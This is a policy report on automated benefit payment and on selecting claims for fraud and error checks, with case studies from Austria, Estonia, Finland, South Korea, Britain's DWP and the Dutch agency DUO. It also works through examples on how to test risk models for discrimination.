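Many well-known life-event services do less than any of these. Singapore's LifeSG app, which began in 2018 as Moments of Life, lets parents register a birth and apply for the state's baby bonus in one place, but they still have to apply. New Zealand's SmartStart, launched in 2016, brings together 55 services for new parents and required four organisations to cooperate. McBride and colleagues put its level of automation well below that of Austria's and Estonia's services.

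Citizens can also receive a service automatically when staff process it by hand. Estonian officials often cite the state benefit for Olympic gold medallists. The government knows who won and can pay them without an application, but a handful of winners a decade is too few to justify writing software. A small agency could likewise start by having a clerk go through the previous week's births.

### Austria, Estonia and Finland's AuroraAI

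Austria's family allowance has the longest run of figures. The registry office enters the birth in a central register, which passes the data to the tax administration. If the tax administration can confirm that the family qualifies, it sends a letter and the money at the same time. In 2015, the first year, 48% of cases needed no contact with the parents. The share rose to 62% in 2016 and was 64% of 85,389 cases in 2021.

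That share has barely moved since 2016, and the Austrian finance ministry's figures show why. Cases that lacked only an account number fell from 16% to 1%, but cases that lacked some other fact stood at 36% in 2015 and 35% (about 30,000 families) in 2021. Those families don't have to start an application, though. They only have to answer when the tax administration asks them for the missing facts.

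Estonia's service for new parents dates from 2019. When a parent registers a birth, the Social Insurance Board emails the parents about the benefits due to them. They log in, enter an account number, and the payments start. They also have to decide when to take parental leave, which can't be determined from a register. In 2023, McBride and colleagues counted this as Estonia's only truly proactive service, even though other governments treat the country as a model. They cite a doctoral thesis that found 34 components in a service built around a birth and 57 in one for military conscription.

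Finland tried to do far more at once with its national AuroraAI programme, which was meant to use personal data to advise people on possible life choices and on public and private services to match. According to FCAI's *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), officials introduced it with the question "What if you could consult your digital twin to steer your life?" The programme had a budget of about 11 million euros and ended in 2022. Tupasela reports in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* that it never produced an AI system that anyone could test.

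Tupasela sat on the programme's ethics board, so he saw its failure from the inside, but he also has a view to defend. He says it communicated largely through PowerPoint slides, treated data as an unproblematic raw material, and never specified what kind of AI it would use. One of the main contractors withdrew because it wasn't clear what the programme expected it to produce. The programme was also muddled about whom it served. It promised to empower citizens but also aimed to relieve the state's finances, and its proponents described inefficient use of public services as "disruptive behaviour".

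Austria's scheme had one payment, one trigger and a rule that officials could check, while AuroraAI had none of these. Finland's plans have since become more modest. The *Programme to promote life-event-based digitalisation*, from Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, sets a goal of about 40 life and business events.

### How much non-take-up disappears

The usual argument for automatic payment is that it would reduce non-take-up. South Korea has recently produced a rough measure of the problem. Since 2021 its residents have been able to join a "welfare membership" that notifies them of benefits they may qualify for. The government used to check members' income and assets only when they joined, but in 2026 it began rechecking them twice a year. Lee (2026), in *South Koreans can now receive regular welfare service alerts through membership program*, reports that the first of these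 checks covered 1.34 million people and led to notices for about 530,000 households. Some of these households won't qualify once an official reviews their case, and all of them still have to apply, but the number is large given that members had already signed up to hear about benefits.

The evidence that automatic payment closes this gap is weaker than its supporters suggest. The German and Austrian figures count applications that parents no longer have to make. Most of those parents would have applied anyway, since almost everyone with a baby hears about child benefit. If the families with incomplete records are also the ones who don't apply, a country could pay two thirds of its families automatically without reducing non-take-up. To measure the effect, an agency would have to compare the share of entitled families, including those missing from its files, that received the money before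 and after the change.

In *Digitization or equality*, Larsson (2020) studied Norway's automatic child benefit and found that most recipients get it without applying. The study focused on those who must apply, because earlier research had found that automation can create extra work for the people it doesn't cover. Automatic payment would probably increase take-up most for means-tested benefits, which people find confusing and sometimes shameful to claim. But these are also the hardest to pay automatically, because they depend on incomes that change from month to month.

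### 10,000 families

A hypothetical example shows where errors occur. A country has 10,000 families entitled to 250 euros a month. Parents originally had to apply, and we assume for simplicity that the office never paid the wrong people. The office then switched to automatic payment.

| | By application | Automatic payment |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled and paid | 8,000 | 9,700 |
| Entitled but unpaid | 2,000 | 300 |
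| Paid without qualifying | 0 | 200 |

This is a good result. An extra 1,700 families get 3,000 euros a year each, or 5.1 million euros in total. But the 300 unpaid families are those with faulty records, not simply what remains of the 2,000. If they used to apply as often as everyone else, 240 of them were getting the money before, so automation has given the benefit to 1,940 families and taken it away from 240.

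A parent whose application fails is given a reason they can dispute, but one of the 300 hears nothing. The mother's name may be misspelt in the birth register, so the software can't match her to her tax record. She has to know that the benefit exists, suspect that something has gone wrong, find out which register contains the mistake, and persuade that register's staff to correct it, while the benefits office tells her that its own system is working. The office could do most of this for her by listing every registered birth for which it has made no payment after six weeks and having someone phone the parents. That list won't include children whose births aren't registered, so the office still needs the paper form.

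The 200 have the opposite problem. One father works for an international organisation that pays its own child benefit, and nobody asked him about it. If a data match reveals this after 18 months, the office will have overpaid 4,500 euros and the family will have spent it. At 100 euros a month, repayment takes nearly four years. The family gave the office no information, false or otherwise. The state offered the money based on its own records and then demanded it back. Debts to the state ruined families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which a later section covers.

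The office can limit each debt to about 500 euros by running a match every two months. A first letter that lists the facts behind the payment, including the address, the child's household and the parents' employers, would let families catch some errors before any debt builds up. When an error is found later, the office should stop the payments and write off the past ones, unless the family knew it didn't qualify or ignored a clear question. Writing off 18 months for all 200 families would cost 900,000 euros, while the 1,700 additional families would receive 7.65 million over the same period. Some people will keep the money without reporting the error, and taxpayers may resent that, but the office made the mistake and is much better placed to prevent the next one.

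If the office paid only when it had no doubts, as Germany plans, it would reduce the 200 wrong payments but increase the 300 missed ones. Paying on every registered birth would have the opposite effect. To remove both errors, parliament could rewrite the law so that entitlement follows whatever the register contains. Larsson and Haldar (2021), in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, call this a trilemma. They argue that a government can have only two of three things: a precise automatic benefit, one that includes everyone, and a policy that doesn't have to bend to the needs of the software. Norway's child benefit has simple rules and a good register, but many parents still don't get it automatically.

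The trilemma applies when software runs alone. Staff can make it much less severe by handling the cases the software leaves over, as they do in Austria when they ask a family for one missing fact. But this costs money, and an agency that justified automation to its finance ministry as a way to cut staff may have nobody left to do the work.

### South Korea's search for households in need

Finding people who are poor or ill and haven't applied for help is much harder than paying a benefit after a birth, because no register records who is in need. South Korea has tried to find them on a larger scale than almost any other country. In February 2014, a mother and her two daughters died by suicide in Songpa, a district of Seoul. They left their last rent and utility payments with a note of apology. The government responded with a system for finding households in trouble, which started in December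 2015.

Kim (2025), who heads a research centre at the country's public welfare-data agency, describes the system in *The Current Status and Implications of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. It uses 47 kinds of data, up from 16 at the start, including electricity and water cut-offs, unpaid health insurance and heavy medical spending. These records point to about 9.5 million people. Machine-learning models, one for people who live alone and another for larger households, narrow the group to about 150,000 people for local welfare teams to contact. The teams phone or visit them, help them apply, and record the result. Analysts then use the results to refine the models.

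Kim gives yearly results up to 2023, and Park (2026) reports the ministry's figures for 2025 in *Number of People Identified and Supported in Welfare Blind Spots Increases 44-Fold*. The percentages below are shares of the people found.

| Year | People found | Helped | With public help | With private help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 114,609 | 18,318 (16%) | 13,996 (12%) | 4,322 (4%) |
| 2019 | 633,075 | 228,009 (36%) | 66,874 (11%) | 161,135 (25%) |
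| 2023 | 1,388,689 | 686,439 (49%) | 131,873 (9%) | 554,566 (40%) |
| 2025 | 1.37 million | 880,000 (64%) | 298,000 (22%) | 579,000 (42%) |

The government emphasises that the share of people helped rose from 16% to 64%. Until 2023, the rise came entirely from private help, such as food banks and charitable donations, while the share getting anything from the state fell. Only 22,963 of the people found in 2023, about one in 60, received basic livelihood benefits, the main support for the poor. The jump in public help by 2025 looks like a real improvement if the ministry still counts the same way.

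Better prediction couldn't have done much about this, because many of the people on the lists are in trouble but have slightly too much income or property to qualify. Kim notes that most municipalities have few charitable resources to offer them instead. The official word for finding such households also means "excavation", and at a 2026 memorial for the Songpa family, Korean anti-poverty groups asked whether the poor were relics to be dug up and then left without support. Their statement, 기초법바로세우기공동행동's *송파 세 모녀 12주기 추모제 “가난은 죄송한 일이 아닙니다” 개최* (2026), calls for reform of the benefit rules instead of more AI, starting with the rule that considers relatives' duty to support a claimant.

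Feedback from local teams may make this worse. If the model is trained on records of who received help, flagging a desperate household that fell just outside the eligibility rules will look like a mistake, and the model will rank similar households lower next time. Kim doesn't report this, but an agency building such a system should record "in need, not eligible" as a separate result.

Nobody can count the households the system misses, and some have come to light only through deaths. The government has widened its search after each such case, including the deaths of a mother and daughter in Jeungpyeong in 2018 and of a mother and two daughters in Suwon in August 2022. The search relied on registered addresses, which are wrong for people who move without telling the authorities, as people hiding from creditors often do. Asia Business Daily's *No More "Se Monyeo Incident"* describes the reforms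 that followed in November 2022, which added data on serious illness. The government also began tracing people by phone number and helping them where they actually live. In 2026, about 3,000 people on the lists still had unresolved cases, some because officials couldn't find them.

Collecting more data also means flagging more households. The Asia Business Daily reported that officials on the visiting teams had an average of 95.3 flagged households each to investigate in 2022, on top of other duties. Kim found no evidence that AI in Korean welfare has reduced routine work, and frontline staff tend to see each new system as another task. Some of the people they visit are upset and want to know how the government learned about their troubles. Researchers whom Kim cites want the government to widen eligibility instead of relying entirely on the data system. They also argue that local outreach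 finds people more effectively than the system.

### An agent that works for the citizen

In all these systems, the state acts first. A citizen could instead have an AI agent that uses information about her circumstances to look for benefits she is missing, fill in the forms and follow up on her applications. She could tell it things a government register may miss, such as cash income from subletting a room or a drop in her working hours last week, and decide what to share with each agency. The agent would also have no reason to put finding overpayments ahead of finding unclaimed money.

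Governments aren't ready to deal with people's AI agents. Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026) reports that Australian tax and benefits officials expect these agents to interact with the government's own, but can't yet reliably establish whom an agent represents. They also don't know who is responsible if someone sets up an agent carelessly and it makes a false claim. This is a serious gap for benefit claimants, because any resulting debt or fraud accusation would be in their name.

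But people are already using chatbots to write to the government. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) found 84 surges in demand across 11 countries that officials or other credible sources blamed on AI, including nine in benefits and social protection. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write legal-sounding text and did the rest themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues say their data can't show how much of the growth AI caused. Officials can recognise a chatbot's prose more easily than they can prove what caused a surge, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

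AI agents could plausibly increase claims by making them easier to file. The effort of claiming has always held down the number of claims, and governments have relied on this. The British benefits department bases its budgets on past take-up, so a sharp rise in valid claims would leave it short of money. According to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, an agent could file an appeal over a council tax band for about 12 pence.

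An office that receives twice as many letters can make applying harder or processing easier, and making applying harder is much quicker. In 14 of the 84 cases, the government had already introduced an obstacle. Japan used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work, but warn that they most deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, so a benefits office would more likely require an in-person appointment or close its online channel. This would stop an AI agent, but also a care worker who can't take a morning off.

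Automatic payment avoids much of this conflict because nobody needs an agent to claim the benefit. *When AI floods government services*, from the Dutch research institute TNO Vector, recommends it for that reason. But automatic payment can take years to build, as Germany's preparations show, and it suits a child benefit far better than a disability benefit, which requires someone to judge how ill a person is. Of the government responses in the 84 cases, 13 involved some redesign, all of it small.

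Agents may prove most useful to people like the 300 families with faulty records. An agent could notice that a payment hasn't come, work out which register has the misspelt name, and keep writing until someone corrects it. For that to work, the office has to accept a correction from an agent that can prove it acts for the mother. The agent doesn't solve her problem if she still has to take the birth certificate to a counter 40 kilometres away.

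## Choosing which benefit claims to check

Once an agency starts paying a benefit, it has to decide which claims to check again. It can check every claim, pick some at random, apply a fixed rule, act on tips from the public, or rank claims with a trained model. These methods find different mistakes and burden different people, and both depend heavily on what the agency counts as a mistake.

### What makes a claim wrong

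Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error, which it defines in *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). In fraud, the claimant gave wrong information or didn't report a change, could be expected to understand that it mattered, and officials at least suspect intent. Claimant error is the same except that officials don't suspect intent. In official error, the department acted wrongly or too late. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for parliament, puts fraud at £6.8 billion in the year to March 2026, claimant error at £2.0 billion and official error at £1.1 billion in its *Report on Accounts* (2026).

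These boundaries mostly favour the agency. A case can count as fraud on suspicion alone, so the £6.8 billion includes cases that no court has examined. An error counts as official only if nobody outside the department responsible materially contributed to it. When a claimant fails to declare income from another DWP benefit, DWP sometimes records a claimant error, although its own files show the payment. The auditors have objected to this since 2018–19 and would call it official error. DWP overpaid about £62 million in 2025–26 because it didn't take account of income from other benefits.

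An agency can find many of its own errors in its files, so it makes sense to look there before asking claimants for bank statements. A model trained on recorded overpayments does not separate the three kinds of overpayment, so a flag from it is not evidence of dishonesty.

Such a model also isn't designed to find people who get too little. In 2025–26, claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for. Official error caused £1.2 billion of this, and the rest arose because claimants hadn't reported something that would have raised their payment. DWP leaves that larger part out of its fraud and error statistics and publishes it separately.

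### Five ways to select

| Method | Cost and yield | Who carries the burden | Can the results train or test a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everyone | Highest cost, finds most errors | Everyone | Yes |
| Random sample | Cheap if small, finds errors at the base rate | Anyone, by chance | Yes, but it yields few wrong claims |
| Fixed rule | Cheap to run, finds only the patterns its authors thought of | People who fit the pattern | Only for claims that fit the rule |
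| Tips | Cheap to collect, slow to sort, quality varies | People whom others notice or dislike | Not fairly |
| Trained model | Costs money to build and maintain, finds most per check if it works | People who resemble past wrong claims | Only its hit rate, unless the office adds random checks |

Checking every claimant is affordable if the check is simple. DWP is introducing a periodic redeclaration, in which Universal Credit claimants confirm their circumstances again, and expects it to save about £1 billion over five years. Fully reviewing every claim would cost much more, because a DWP reviewer gets through only about one a day. Even a simple check is a burden for people who struggle with forms, and they are the most likely to lose money by missing one.

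Tips can reveal facts that no register records, such as a partner moving in, but they can also come from an angry former partner. A model trained on the results would learn to predict whom people report, which depends on family quarrels and what neighbours overhear as well as on wrong claims.

When a trained model chooses which claims to check, the results cover only the claims it flagged. If analysts treat the unchecked claims as correct when they train the next model, it will learn that similar claims are safe. Random checks prevent this and are also the best way to discover new kinds of error that no rule covers yet.

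### A model that flags 10,000 claims

Suppose an office pays 100,000 claims and 5,000 of them are wrong. Its model flags 10,000 claims, and officials find that 2,000 of those are wrong, a hit rate of 20%. The office has checked 8,000 people whose claims were correct and missed 3,000 wrong claims.

Checking 10,000 claims at random would find about 500 wrong ones and disturb 9,500 people whose claims were correct. The office would have to check 40,000 claims to find 2,000 wrong ones this way. If a check costs £300 and each wrong claim found saves £2,400, roughly the average in British reviews, the model's 10,000 checks cost £3 million and save £4.8 million. The same number of random checks also costs £3 million but saves only £1.2 million.

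The office can estimate how many wrong claims the model missed by checking a random 2,000 of the 90,000 unflagged claims. If the model missed 3,000, the office should find about 67 in the sample, which scales up to an estimate of around 3,000, with a margin of roughly 700 either way. These checks cost £600,000, a fifth of what the office spends on checking the flagged claims, and they also produce fair data for the next model.

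The harm to the 8,000 correctly paid households depends on what the office does after flagging them. A 15-minute phone call to each is a nuisance and takes 2,000 hours of their time in total. The office could instead ask for documents within two weeks and stop the payments of anyone who misses the deadline. If one in ten misses it, 800 of these households lose their income for a while. If the office stops every flagged payment until an official has finished the check, all 8,000 lose their income for a while. The hit rate is 20% in every case, so it can't justify a threshold on its own. An office that stops payments should flag far fewer people than one that makes calls.

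A savings target has the opposite effect. The model ranks the claims most likely to be wrong first, so each further batch contains fewer wrong ones. For example, the second 10,000 claims might contain 900 wrong ones and the third 10,000 might contain 600.

| Claims checked | Wrong claims found | Correct claimants checked | Savings | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | £4.8 million | £3 million |
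| 20,000 | 2,900 | 17,100 | £7.0 million | £6 million |
| 30,000 | 3,500 | 26,500 | £8.4 million | £9 million |

If ministers ask for £8 million in savings, the office has to lower the threshold until it checks nearly 30,000 claims. It then disturbs more than three times as many people with correct claims, and spends more than it saves. Managers might not notice, because a target for gross savings doesn't include the cost of the checks. If the office counted that cost, it would stop at 10,000 claims, and if it also counted claimants' time and lost income, it might stop sooner.

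### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

DWP started Targeted Case Reviews of Universal Credit in 2022 with seven reviewers, and about 6,000 people now do the work, many of them employed by the outsourcing company TP. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the procedure. Software picks claims using simple rules and adds some at random. A reviewer looks through the claim and asks for evidence through the claimant's online account. The claimant has two weeks to send it, and DWP may suspend the payment if they don't. After a telephone interview, the reviewer closes the case, arranges a correction, or passes it to the fraud team. TP's staff refer any decision about entitlement to DWP.

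| Year | Claims reviewed | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate | Estimated savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23, from August | 25,000 | 34% | 32% | £14 million |
| 2023–24 | 202,000 | 25% | 24% | £89 million |
| 2024–25 | 924,000 | 24% | 20% | £478 million |

Over the three years, roughly 900,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The programme cost about £358 million and saved an estimated £581 million, or £1.60 for every pound spent. Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the reviews had initially returned £7 for every pound, then corrected the record to say that DWP had initially expected that return. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives savings of over £1 billion for the same period, perhaps because it counts money that DWP expects to save in later years. Even the auditors' figure of £581 million includes an estimate of future overpayments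 prevented.

The falling hit rate looks like the constructed example, where more checks meant fewer finds per check. The savings target also rose, from £2 billion by 2026–27 to £13.6 billion by March 2030. But savings per review stayed roughly level, at about £560 in the first year, £440 in the second and £520 in the third. So the reviewers seem to be finding fewer but larger errors, which isn't what happens when an office simply works its way down a list.

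In 2024–25, the reviews had a hit rate of 20%, but DWP's statisticians found errors in 24% of the Universal Credit claims they drew at random. DWP told the auditors that the two exercises aren't really comparable, because the reviews look for high-value errors while the statisticians record any error above 10 pence.

This reply is more plausible than it sounds. In the latest random sample, DWP found 24 in 100 claims incorrect, of which 21 were overpaid. That 21% is a share of all claims, so it isn't the hit rate of the reviews. Only 7 in 100 claims came from people who did not qualify at all, but those cases could account for most of the money overpaid. A programme that found only those cases would have a modest hit rate and still recover a lot. In addition, a specialist team checks the random sample and may catch more errors than an ordinary reviewer does.

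DWP's second argument is harder to assess. Its 2024 equality analysis found that people with some protected characteristics, such as age or disability, are overrepresented among those reviewed. DWP justified this by saying that targeting finds more error, by around 12 percentage points. If that refers to the hit rate, the same reviewers would find errors in only about 8% to 12% of randomly chosen claims, at most half the rate the statisticians find. DWP already reviews some claims at random, so it could clear this up by publishing the hit rate and the money recovered for both random and targeted reviews.

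### The 2026 test of a review model

IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that DWP is now testing a model on live claims. The model would select claims for these reviews, and it appears to be one of four that DWP had in development a year earlier. The other three look for undeclared self-employed earnings, savings and partners.

A fair test would compare the model with both the present rules and random selection, using the same reviewers and the same definition of an error. Showing only that the model beats random selection would prove little, since DWP says its present rules already do that. The results should also include the money found per review and the number of people with correct claims who had a payment suspended.

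The model has had little outside scrutiny so far. In October 2026 the National Audit Office published a report on innovation at DWP, based partly on six case examples. It concluded that the department was experimenting in valuable ways, including with AI that keeps child maintenance payments going, but should apply good practice more consistently. Its conclusion doesn't assess how the department selects claims for review.

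The same month, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the figures varied by protected characteristic. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister replied narrowly that DWP doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That could be true even if a model selected a claim for review and the reviewer then sent it to the fraud team. The minister also repeated a commitment to £14.6 billion in gross savings from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31.

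Evidence from the claimants' side is limited. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) carried out the first empirical study of the reviews, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, at the University of York. They interviewed 22 people who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process, given that similar programmes elsewhere have led to systemic failures. We can't tell from 22 interviews how common bad experiences are, but the welfare advisers and researchers whom the auditors consulted had similar worries. They questioned whether claimants needed to send so much information and whether vulnerable people could get through the process.

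DWP reviewers now phone claimants before asking for evidence if they are worried about the person's welfare, and they can now pause a review if someone is in hospital. These arrangements would matter just as much if a model selected the claims, because the two-week deadline applies however DWP picks them.

### The model for advance payments

DWP's record with an earlier model is the best guide to what might happen next. New claimants usually wait weeks for their first Universal Credit payment and can ask for an advance, which they repay. After DWP moved these requests online, fraudsters made an estimated 100,000 false claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Since May 2022, DWP has used a trained model to score the requests and flag the riskiest. It pauses a flagged payment until a caseworker has decided on the request. DWP doesn't show caseworkers the score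 or tell them that a model flagged the case. It also mixes in some low-risk requests so that caseworkers don't assume every request is fraudulent.

According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the model was 2.9 times as good as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. DWP says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions", which is confusing. If half the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio couldn't exceed two, because that half would be as risky as the flagged group. Presumably DWP sampled the two groups at the same rate, which would make the comparison sound.

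It also counts a flag as correct whenever a caseworker refuses the advance, even if an honest claimant couldn't find the right document in time.

The assessment compares how often the model flagged each group with how often those flags were correct. Each figure is relative to a comparison group, so 2.00 means twice as often.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flag correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
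| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and was right much less often when it did. DWP accepted that the model wasn't working as well as it should for older people and promised to retrain it. (For people over 65 the flagging ratio was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

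The figures for foreign nationals are harder to interpret. Flags on them were correct about as often as flags on British people, so the model may have been picking up a real difference in how often caseworkers refuse requests from the two groups. But foreign nationals were more than twice as likely to be flagged wrongly. The next section discusses fairness measures and which of these facts should count as unfairness.

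DWP judged the result for couples good because both figures are below one. This seems wrong, because the model flagged couples almost as often as single people, but its flags on couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. This gap in accuracy is bigger than the one DWP called a problem among people aged 55 to 65.

Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the assessment could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional questions about others, such as ethnicity and disability. Amnesty International warned MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, found statistically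 significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP nevertheless said in its annual report for that year that the results raised no immediate concerns of discrimination.

A wrong flag usually did limited damage. People whose advance DWP then approved typically faced a delay of one day, though a day can matter to someone who needs the advance to buy food. The direct savings were small too. In a letter to MPs, DWP put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, and credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud. DWP can't separate the cost of the model from its other spending on data analysis, so nobody outside the department can tell whether the model has paid for itself.

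The selection criteria remain confidential. Trendall found that DWP had withheld details from 17 fields of the model's official transparency record, saying they could help fraudsters. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the exact facts that raise a score, but a weak one for hiding hit rates or results by group, which would be of little use to a fraudster.

Secret criteria can still be inspected. The IMA, which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into complaints about the model and got access to classified information, including on a site visit. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA was satisfied that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model and closed the case. But the model could still be using proxies for nationality, and DWP's figures show a large difference between nationalities.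 An inspector should therefore ask for results as well as the list of inputs. Anyone checking what has changed since the promise to retrain the model should start with the assessment of its effectiveness that DWP sent MPs in July 2026.

### The Dutch call for random checks

A Dutch government advisory commission wants a halt to data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Before resuming, the commission says, the government should show that profiling works and doesn't discriminate. Profiling here means selecting people by statistical signs of risk, whether through fixed rules, points lists or trained models. The government set up the commission, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, partly because of the childcare benefits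 scandal. The commission published its *Principes voor profilering* (2026) on 7 May.

The commission could cite recent cases. The tax authority had used nationality to select childcare benefit claims for checks, and the student finance agency, DUO, had mostly investigated students from migrant backgrounds for misuse of the grant for living away from home. The government apologised to the students, repaid fines and paid compensation.

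As alternatives, the commission suggests random samples or, where possible, checks on everyone, along with better ways of picking up signals and further research. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, said research shows that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling, but did not name a study.

This is wrong as a general claim. DWP's advances model found fraud at nearly three times the rate of a random sample. The Universal Credit reviews give the claim some support, since they had a lower hit rate than the random sample, but the two exercises defined an error differently. Whether random checks can match targeted ones depends partly on how many claims are wrong. If 24 in 100 are wrong, a perfect model can do only about four times as well as random checks, and a mediocre one might do no better than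 random. If 5 in 100 are wrong, a perfect model could do 20 times as well, so giving up targeting could lose much more.

The commission's better argument is that random selection spreads the burden of being checked. Suppose an office checks a random tenth of its claimants every year. Over five years, about four in ten would be checked at least once, but fewer than one in 100 would be checked three or more times. A model could flag the same honest person in all five years. Ghebreab also objects that agencies define success as catching more offenders, when it should include justice and trust in government. Random selection is easy to explain to the person selected, too, but officials can still treat some people more harshly than others after selecting them.

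The commission accepts that a halt would have far-reaching effects on agencies. In June 2026 the Dutch MP Beckerman asked the government to carry out the recommendations (*Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). The government planned to give its view as part of a wider response to the commission's work. DUO is developing a new system to find students who misuse the grant. According to Delta's *Commission*, the education minister has promised an independent audit before the system is used.

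Britain's DWP defends targeting more fully. It argues that it has to do something about people who set out to steal, and that asking everyone for evidence before paying an advance would be inefficient and add steps for every honest claimant. This is a good argument against full checks on urgent payments, but a weaker one against random checks on claims already in payment, where nobody is waiting for money.

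An agency can combine methods by running a lottery in which every claim has some chance of selection and riskier claims have a higher one. If it records the odds, it can weight the results to represent all claims fairly. A claim with a one in 50 chance counts as 50 similar claims, and one with an even chance counts as two. The agency can also cap how often it checks the same person without new evidence. This approach finds fewer errors than following the model strictly, but far more than a plain lottery if the model is any good. DUO could test its own model by checking a few thousand students at random alongside those the new system selects, and publishing both hit rates.

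## Testing a risk model for discrimination

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency DUO chose which students to investigate with a points rule based on three facts about them. The rule gave more points to vocational students, younger students and students registered close to their parents' address (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). A student could score up to 180 points, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. Staff then went down the list of students and decided whom to visit at home.

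The rule didn't use a student's origin. But journalists spoke to 32 lawyers who had represented accused students, and 97% of the lawyers' 376 cases involved students from ethnic minorities (DutchNews.nl, 2023). According to Privacy-Web (2024), the rule scored more than 350,000 students, and DUO never evaluated how it worked.

A test could have revealed the discrimination years earlier. The steps aren't complicated, though deciding what the results mean is harder. The agency chooses groups to compare, gets lawful data on them, compares how often the model flags each group and how often it is right, and looks for proxies for group membership. It repeats these steps once the model is in use.

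### Groups and lawful data

Most of the groups to test come from equality law, which protects characteristics including ethnic origin, sex, age, disability and religion. The agency should add any group that its own rules single out. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) argues that DUO also discriminated by social and economic position, because its rule automatically gave vocational students more points. The agency should settle the list before it sees any results, so that analysts can't leave out groups whose results are embarrassing or keep adding groups until they find a gap that arose by chance.

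European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not data on age or sex. The EU's AI Act allows an exception where the restricted data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but Holstege and colleagues say it is still uncertain how the two laws interact.

DUO eventually got round the problem with help from the national statistics office, which linked its own records on origin to DUO's files and returned only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used totals for 1,401 groups of students, so the auditors never learned any individual's origin. Britain's DWP might try a similar method to test whether its advances model discriminates by ethnicity.

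If no such data exist, an auditor can start from the model's results. Holstege and colleagues offer free software that sorts people into clusters with different flagging rates, then checks the differences on data not used to form the clusters. It found three clusters among 214,599 students from 2014. DUO's rule had rated 50% of one cluster as high risk, against 19% and 3% of the others. An estimated 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. The software never used origin, so it couldn't establish discrimination. But it singled out vocational students living near their parents, and DUO staff could then have asked who those students were.

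### Comparing the rates

Suppose an office pays 10,000 claims from each of two groups. Errors occur in 10% of the first group's claims and 5% of the second's. The model finds half of the errors in each group, and a quarter of its flags in each group are correct.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,000 | 500 |
| Claims flagged | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims found | 500 | 250 |
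| Correct claims flagged | 1,500 | 750 |
| Selection rate (share of all claims flagged) | 20% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate (share of correct claims flagged) | 16.7% | 7.9% |

The office can correctly say that flagged claimants are equally likely to have done something wrong in both groups, but a claimant from the first group can still correctly object that innocent people in her group are twice as likely to face a check as those in the second.

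Careful programming can't remove this conflict. Call the base rate *b*, the share of wrong claims that the model finds *s*, and the hit rate *h*. The model then finds *b* × *s* of all claims to be wrong, and for each of those it flags (1 − *h*)/*h* correct ones. Dividing by the share of claims that are correct gives:

false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *s* × (1 − *h*)/*h*

If *s* and *h* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the model makes no false flags or finds no errors. Even a perfect model would have unequal selection rates here, flagging 10% of one group and 5% of the other.

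The office could instead flag 1,500 claims in each group. It might then find 425 wrong claims in the first group and 320 in the second. The false positive rates are nearly equal, at 11.9% and 12.4%, because most claims in both groups are correct and most flags fall on correct claims. But the hit rates are now 28% and 21%, so the office is checking people in the second group on weaker grounds. It also misses 575 wrong claims in the first group and only 180 in the second.

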